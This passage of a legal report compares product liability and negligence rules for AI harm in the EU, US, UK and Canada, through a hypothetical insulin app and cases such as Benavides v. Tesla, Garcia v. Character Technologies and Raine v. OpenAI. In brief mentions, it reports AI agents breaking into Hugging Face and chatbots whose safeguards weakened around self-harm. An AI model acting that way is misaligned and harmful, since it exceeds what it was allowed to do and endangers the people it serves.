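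There is a good case that they are, at least in part. A provider must meet both articles before it places a high-risk system on the market. Article 14 aims to reduce risks, including those to health and safety, and Article 13 requires the instructions to describe such risks. The directive's preamble also gives the example of a product that lacks legally required logging functions. The AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, so the legislators seem to have had requirements of this kind in mind.

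But the presumption covers only requirements intended to protect against the kind of damage the person suffered. In the insulin case, it should apply if the instructions omitted the dangers of exercise. Omitting how much computing power the app needs would also breach Article 13, but would probably be irrelevant to the man's injury. Parts of both articles also protect fundamental rights, and someone with a broken wrist could not rely on a breach of those parts.

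The deployer's duties in Article 26, by contrast, concern how an organisation uses a system. A hospital's failure to train its nurses does not show that the product breaches a safety requirement. A missing notice under Article 50 would not normally trigger the presumption either, because the notice is meant to prevent deception, not physical injury.

### New liability before the high-risk duties

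The new liability rules start almost 12 months before the AI Act's main high-risk duties for listed uses, and almost 20 months before those for AI in regulated products. The insulin app would probably fall into the second group, as a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment. In June 2027 the man could not rely on a breach of Article 13 or 14, because neither would bind the company yet.

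Other safety laws would also help the claimant. The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to control risks and supply adequate instructions, and a breach of those rules could trigger the same presumption of defectiveness. For many consumer products without their own safety law, a breach of the General Product Safety Regulation can have the same effect.

The man might also cite Articles 13 and 14 as evidence of what a careful developer could already have done. The company would reply that the EU postponed them, so nobody was entitled to expect compliance. That reply is somewhat persuasive for detailed technical requirements, since the standards were not ready, but weak for the override, because people could expect to be able to stop a dangerous machine long before the AI Act existed.

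The gap may also last longer than the time between these dates, because the AI Act exempts systems already on the market. If the app stays unchanged, a patient it injures in 2032 might still be unable to use the presumption based on Articles 13 and 14.

A company that met every duty in the AI Act could still be liable for an unsafe app. Under Article 11 of the directive, complying with a legal requirement exempts a manufacturer only if that compliance caused the defect.

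### Which defences remain?

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it placed the product on the market. It cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. The app company, for example, could not use the defence for a faulty update that it had sent out. If the company offered a safety update that the man never installed, it might escape liability for the missing update or pay less because of his carelessness.

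The company can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company's staff knew. Doctors have long known that exercise affects insulin needs, so this defence should fail here.

Under Article 13 of the directive, a manufacturer is no less liable because a third party, such as a person overseeing an AI system, also contributed to the damage. If a hospital's dosing system recommended a harmful dose and a nurse carelessly approved it, the manufacturer could not pay the patient less because of her mistake. It might be able to recover some of the money from the hospital under national law.

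If the injured person was also overseeing the system, their own fault can reduce the compensation. The company might argue that the man should have disconnected the pump or eaten sugar immediately. If the court reduced his claim by a quarter, he would receive about €2,960 of his €3,950. A reduction would be hard to justify if he was already confused by low blood sugar.

A claimant has three years to sue from the date they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Claims normally expire ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

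### The same injury under the old and new law

The table assumes that the app was the same on both launch dates and had no substantial modification before the accident.

| Question | Launched on 1 December 2026 | Launched on 15 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Which rules apply? | National law based on the 1985 directive | National law based on the new directive |
| Is the app a product? | Open to dispute | Yes |
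| Can the court order disclosure? | Only as far as national law allows | Yes, if the claim is plausible |
| Does EU legislation provide presumptions? | No | Yes, under Article 10 |
| Can he recover the €350 for his glasses? | No, because it is below the threshold | Yes |
| Possible compensation, before pain and suffering | €3,600 | €3,950 |

The difference in the rules on evidence matters much more than the €350 difference. Under the old rules, the man might need an expert to show that the model was defective without having access to it. He could still win, because the CJEU held in 2017 that national courts may rely on serious, specific and consistent circumstantial evidence, but he would depend much more on national procedure.

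He could avoid most of this difficulty by relying on the override, because anyone can film the app and time how long it takes to change a dose without knowing how the model works. If the court accepted that the app was a product, he might win on this point even if it launched on 1 December. The new presumptions help most when the only possible defect is inside the model.

### Which countries have transposed the directive?

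The 27 member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, another 12 states had drafts and seven had taken first steps. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

Germany has since adopted its law, which parliament passed on 8 October and the official gazette published on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) called it the first comprehensive reform of German product liability since 1989. At least four countries were therefore ready by early December, and the total may be higher because Slovakia and the Netherlands were aiming to adopt their laws in the autumn. Austria's justice ministry consulted on a draft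 until 12 November, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

Northern Ireland must also implement the directive by 9 December, although it is outside the EU (CMS's *Transposition Time*).

A country's delay in transposing the directive could matter a great deal to the man with diabetes, because a directive alone imposes no duties on a private company. The court would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, but could not rewrite that law. He might be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay, but that would require another lawsuit.

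Member states generally may not make their rules stricter or more lenient than the directive, but some differences remain. Finland will continue to hold manufacturers liable for defects that nobody could have discovered, while Germany will still let them use this as a defence, except for genetically engineered products. According to Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden have also proposed less demanding wording than the directive's "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumptions easier to use. The directive does not expressly allow that change, so the courts may have to decide whether it is lawful.

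### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive alongside the new product liability rules. It would have covered claims under national fault law, where the claimant must prove that someone was careless and that this caused the harm. It would not have introduced strict liability. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a proven fault had caused an AI system's output.

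The proposal might have helped the woman refused the car loan. If the software firm's instructions had required the bank to check every missed payment before scoring an applicant, and the bank had skipped the check, a court might have presumed that this failure caused her low score. She would still have needed a national law that compensates purely financial loss, and some countries restrict such compensation. The bank could also have argued that the loan officer made the decision and the AI system only gave advice, a situation the proposal was not meant to cover.

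The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes this to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make the EU more competitive. The Commission also saw no prospect of agreement on the text.

Some members of the European Parliament want the withdrawn rules back. In a debate in October 2026, the Maltese socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger and asked for a law that would also cover testing and development. But the Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act already gives the EU a full set of rules. According to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, also considers the Act sufficient to deal with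 the risks of autonomous agents.

Van Sparrentak's comparison is less persuasive now that the new product liability directive treats software much like a charger. A homeowner can already bring a strict liability claim if an AI-controlled device burns down their house. But Kokalari's answer is incomplete because the AI Act is mainly about preventing harm and fining companies, and doesn't give injured people a general right to compensation.

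The two laws still leave gaps between them. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026. Product liability would not compensate a company like Hugging Face, because it protects only individuals. It also would not normally cover a model that its developer was still testing and had not yet placed on the market. Nor would it compensate the bank's customers for purely financial loss, which the directive excludes.

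Opponents fairly point out that national negligence and contract law already cover some of these cases, and that another EU law would add costs for companies still adapting to the AI Act. A limited law on evidence would probably cost less than general strict liability and would help people who cannot see why an AI system failed. It would do little for people whose national law does not compensate their kind of loss, so bringing back the 2022 proposal would not close every gap.

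## Liability for AI harm in American, British and Canadian law

If the man with the insulin app lived in Manchester, he would probably have to prove that the app's developer was careless. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, but it mostly leaves out software that is not part of a physical product, as SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) explains. In Canada, outside Quebec, he would also rely mainly on negligence. In the United States, he could bring a product liability claim under state law if the court accepted that an app is a product.

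None of the three countries has a general statute on liability for AI, so courts adapt existing types of legal claim. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, concluded in July 2026 that English law can largely handle AI harm this way. Its statement is not law, but English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*.

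### Four claims and what they require

| Claim | What the claimant has to prove | Role of transparency | Role of human supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design defect | The design was unreasonably dangerous and caused the injury | Logs and test results can show what went wrong and whether the maker knew of the risk | A design that depends on an inattentive person can itself be defective |
| Failure to warn | The maker gave no adequate warning of a risk, and a warning would have prevented the harm | The missing information is the basis of the claim | The warning has to reach the person who is meant to step in |
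| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and caused foreseeable harm | Poor records can count against the defendant | Using an AI output without checking it may be careless |
| Misrepresentation | The claimant reasonably relied on a false statement and lost by it | Overstating what a system can do may create the liability | Nobody checked what the system told customers |

Florida courts use two tests for a design defect. Under one, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the other, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting that design made the product unsafe. As with the insulin app's override, a claimant can focus on a visible feature, such as a weak alarm or a missing age check.

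Human oversight is part of the standard of care in negligence. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the UKJT considers that a professional who fails to oversee an AI system's output is likely to be negligent, and that failing to tell a client about the use of AI may be a breach of duty. If a company has not kept records that show what happened, a court may draw inferences in the claimant's favour.

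Human review does not necessarily protect the developer from liability. In the UKJT's example of a tool that reads medical scans, the developer may owe the patient a duty if it should have known that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to spot. The more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*.

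Misrepresentation is the most useful of the four for people who have lost only money, because the other three usually require an injury or damage to property. It would not help the woman who was refused the car loan, because she did not act on a false statement by the bank.

### Benavides v. Tesla: the crash and the claims

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving home from work in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot could steer within a lane and adjust the car's speed, but the driver had to supervise it constantly, and Tesla's instructions warned drivers not to use it on roads with stop signs or crossing traffic. McGee was on such a road in Key Largo, Florida, trying to book a flight by phone, when he dropped the phone and bent down to find it. With his foot on the accelerator, he ran a stop sign at about 62 mph in a 45 mph zone and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides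 Leon, a 22-year-old student who was standing beside it, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon argued that Tesla should not have let drivers use Autopilot on roads it could not handle, and that the car did too little to keep drivers attentive. The car measured attention by the force of the driver's hands on the wheel. A driver who ignored its warnings got a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot only until he put the car in park and back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the drive that ended in the crash, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. One of the plaintiffs' experts believed that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash.

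In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom let the claims for defective design and failure to warn go to trial but dismissed those for negligent misrepresentation and defective manufacture. McGee admitted that he had not driven safely, but he also testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision, so a jury could find that he was not solely responsible. Stempel (2025) reported that the warning claim survived partly because drivers might struggle to find Autopilot's risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen. A company that discloses a limitation can therefore still face a claim that it put the warning in the wrong place.

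The plaintiffs also had trouble getting the car's records. According to Electrek, the judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, because an independent researcher had recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. Tesla had said it made a mistake and did not withhold the evidence on purpose (Fortune (2025)).

### How the jury reached $243 million

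On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It assessed the losses of the dead woman's parents at $59 million (Hanson Bridgett, 2025) and Angulo's at $70 million. Tesla owed its share of those sums. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which McGee's share of the fault did not reduce because they punish a defendant for its own conduct.

| | Full amount | Tesla's part |
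|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59.0 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70.0 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200.0 million | $200.0 million |
| Total | $329.0 million | $242.6 million |

McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum. Tesla had rejected an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial.

Tesla (2025) asked the judge to set the verdict aside or reduce the award. It argued that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries, that it had no duty to warn him and had warned him extensively anyway, and that the jury should not have heard Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot. It also argued that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation awarded against the defendant, which would limit them to about $128 million and reduce the total to about $170 million. If the cap were based on the full $129 million in losses,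 it would be $387 million, well above the punitive award.

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in a decision made public on 20 February 2026. She found that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026)). Tesla appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. The court appears not to have ruled by early December, so the verdict stands but is not final.

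Several groups support Tesla in the appeal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented this crash. The plaintiffs wanted the car to restrict where Autopilot worked, monitor the driver with a camera and brake for obstacles outside its lane. The Chamber says these features were not standard at the time, and that the last could make a car brake for nonexistent hazards and be hit from behind. Florida law does require courts to judge a product by the state of the art when the company made it.

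The point about false braking is good but answers only part of the case. A longer lockout after a strikeout would have needed no new sensor, and neither would blocking Autopilot on unsuitable roads if the car already knew where it was. The challenge to the punitive damages seems stronger. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) notes that the jury blamed the driver for most of the accident and argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. The Eleventh Circuit could uphold Tesla's liability and still remove most of the damages.

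### Was the driver a "moral crumple zone"?

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had limited control over it. This protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her main examples are the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France flight 447.

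Benavides fits her theory only in part. The jury put 67% of the fault on McGee, the nearest human, and Tesla wanted him to bear all of it. But he chose the road, pressed the accelerator and looked away, so it is hard to say the jury misattributed that fault. Tesla also had to bear most of the damages, 74% of the $329 million.

His inattention was also predictable. The US road safety regulator investigated Autopilot in about two million Teslas and listed 467 crashes and 14 deaths. It concluded that the system's controls may not be enough to prevent crashes caused by a lack of driver engagement (NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls*). If many drivers fail in the same way, individual carelessness is unlikely to be the reason. That supports Elish's view that investigators should look beyond the last person who could have acted.

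It probably also mattered that the victim was a bystander. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury did not blame Tesla. A bystander has done nothing wrong, so a jury that wants to compensate her family has more reason to examine the company's part.

Elish's argument fits a criminal case better. In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its oversight of its drivers. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

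Individual employees are less likely to have to pay civil claims, because the employer is normally liable for an employee's negligence at work and has more money. A nurse who approved a harmful dose proposed by an AI system could still lose her job, and that loss would not be reflected in any award of damages.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict product liability applies to products, while someone harmed by a service usually has to prove negligence. Lawyers for chatbot developers also argue that a chatbot's words are speech and that the First Amendment limits liability for them.

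*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first major test. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with characters on the app Character.AI. She sued the app's developer, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of her claims to proceed, including those for defective design and failure to warn. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

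That distinction is useful but hard to apply. An age check is clearly part of the design. But if a developer trains a chatbot to sound affectionate, the affection is both a design choice and part of the content the user reads. No appeal court will resolve this in Garcia's case, because she and several other families agreed in January 2026 to settle with Character Technologies and Google on undisclosed terms. Judge Conway's ruling decided only that the case could continue, and it does not bind other courts.

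Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing his plans with ChatGPT. His parents sued that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, and the case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, is still pending. They point out that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material and say it chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)). This alternative-design argument is fairly strong if the same technique would have worked for both. OpenAI denies liability, saying that Raine broke its terms of use by getting around its safeguards and that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

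A San Francisco judge ordered on 30 January 2026 that the Raine case proceed together with others against OpenAI. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, while The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) and others give 12. In August another judge, Ethan Schulman, appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported. These cases do not appear to have produced a ruling yet on whether ChatGPT is a product. A related federal lawsuit over another user's suicide is proceeding separately, after a judge declined in April to wait for the state courts.

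Neither Garcia nor Raine has established what warning a chatbot needs. Character.AI already reminded users that everything its characters said was made up, but that reminder did not warn teenagers that they may become dependent on a character, and it gave their parents no information. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. This seems like a risk a developer should disclose, and the plaintiffs will want to know when OpenAI discovered it. They would still have to persuade a jury that a warning would have changed what happened.

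### A company answers for its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about flights after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page on the airline's website correctly stated that the discount was not available after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

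In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this and found negligent misrepresentation. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and customers had no reason to check one part of its website against another. Moffatt received about C$812, including interest and fees. A small-claims ruling binds no other court, but its reasoning is simple and has found support elsewhere. The UKJT likewise thinks English courts are likely to attribute a chatbot's statements to a business that presents it as speaking with its authority. A clear disclaimer that the output is AI-generated and unreviewed may reduce that risk, though it would not suit a chatbot meant to tell customers the rules.

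### When voluntary standards count as evidence of care

In negligence cases, courts compare the defendant with a reasonable person or company in the same position. Industry guidance and technical standards can help a court decide what that person or company would have done. The UKJT expects English courts to consider industry guidance, expert evidence, and how the defendant chose and tested its model.

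Following common practice is evidence of care, but it does not guarantee a defence. In the classic American case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand still held the two tugs' owners liable, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. A developer whose competitors also failed to test for a known danger could be held liable for the same reason.

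A voluntary text carries more weight if it existed at the time, addressed the risk that caused the harm and was specific enough for a witness to say whether the company had followed it. The OECD principles are usually too general to meet the last condition. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, is more detailed, but it mainly describes how to organise efforts to find and reduce risks and does not set an acceptable error rate. Even if a hospital followed the framework and could show that it had a sensible process, an injured patient could still show that nobody had tested the system on people like her.

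In a negligence case, breaking a law usually counts for more than ignoring a standard. In many US states, violating a safety statute can establish carelessness by itself if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Four of the eight cases described in the request to coordinate the OpenAI litigation include negligence claims of this kind.

A few states go further and give companies a defence for following a named framework:

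| State | What the company gets | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Since January 2026, a defence under the state's AI law if it finds a violation through internal review while substantially following NIST's generative AI profile or a similar recognised framework | Applies only when the attorney general enforces that law |
| Ohio, Utah and Iowa | A defence to tort claims over data breaches for following a recognised cybersecurity framework, such as NIST's | Does not cover harmful AI outputs |
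| Tennessee | A defence under the state's privacy law for a programme based on NIST's privacy framework | Applies only to enforcement of that law |

Colorado's repealed 2024 AI Act had a similar defence. None of the defences in the table would have helped Tesla or OpenAI against an injured person's claim. The records of a company that has adopted the NIST framework are therefore useful evidence, but they do not give it immunity.

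### Two proposals to change the law

The AI LEAD Act would settle whether AI systems count as products in US law by classifying them as such. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. Under the bill, injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government could sue developers for defective design, inadequate warnings, breach of express warranty, or selling an unreasonably dangerous system. A company that used the system could be liable as a developer if it substantially modified or deliberately misused it.

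The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee, and it had not become law by early December 2026. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, when Durbin also retires. Several senators from both parties have since called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

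Britain is moving more slowly towards reform but may be more likely to achieve it. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, considers the 1987 Act "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI (*Product Liability Terms of Reference*, 2025). On 8 October 2026 it opened a consultation that runs until 14 January 2027. Much like the EU's new rules, its provisional proposals would count software and AI systems as products, compensate people for destroyed or corrupted data, and let courts presume a defect where evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain.

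The Law Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, according to its *Product liability* page. Parliament would then have to legislate, so the man in Manchester should not expect to benefit before 2028. The government also plans to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches, building on the Law Commission's work (Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*).

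### Strict liability or fault?

The main argument for strict liability is that the developer, unlike the injured person, can test the system, change it and insure against its failures. Fault rules also work badly when carelessness is hard to prove. Suppose a developer could spend $1 million on a test that would prevent $3 million of injuries, but victims would prove in only one case in five that skipping it was careless. Skipping the test would then cost the developer an expected $600,000, which is less than the price of the test. If it had to pay for every injury, skipping the test would cost it $3 million.

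Strict liability can also influence how widely a company releases a system, because the company must pay even for accidents that happen when it is careful. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that a company liable only for carelessness has no reason to consider those accidents. It may therefore sell too much of a dangerous product.

Defenders of fault-based liability reply that a careful company should not have to insure everyone. The Chamber calls large awards for human error an "innovation tax". Its best point is that a company may pay for the harm its product causes but earn nothing from the harm it prevents. If a driver-assistance system prevented 100 crashes and caused 20, its maker could face 20 lawsuits, while the people it saved would never know. The maker may earn more from buyers who want a safer car, but not from the pedestrians it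 spares. Fault also gives users a reason to be careful, although strict liability can do this too if it reduces compensation for people who contribute to their own injuries.

American design-defect law is often called strict, but a jury that weighs a design against a reasonable alternative decides much the same question as it would in a negligence case. The consumer-expectations test is stricter because it focuses on the product rather than on how carefully the company behaved.

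Strict liability seems the better rule for specialised systems that can physically injure people, such as insulin apps and driver assistance, because their developers know the intended use and can test for it. The case for strict liability is weaker when another company adapts a general-purpose model to a task the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, because that company is better placed to prevent the harm.

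How a court divides compensation between defendants may matter as much to the victim as the standard of liability. In Florida, Tesla owed only a third of the compensation, so the victims bore the risk that McGee could not pay the rest. Under the EU's rules, a manufacturer in the same position would owe the full amount.
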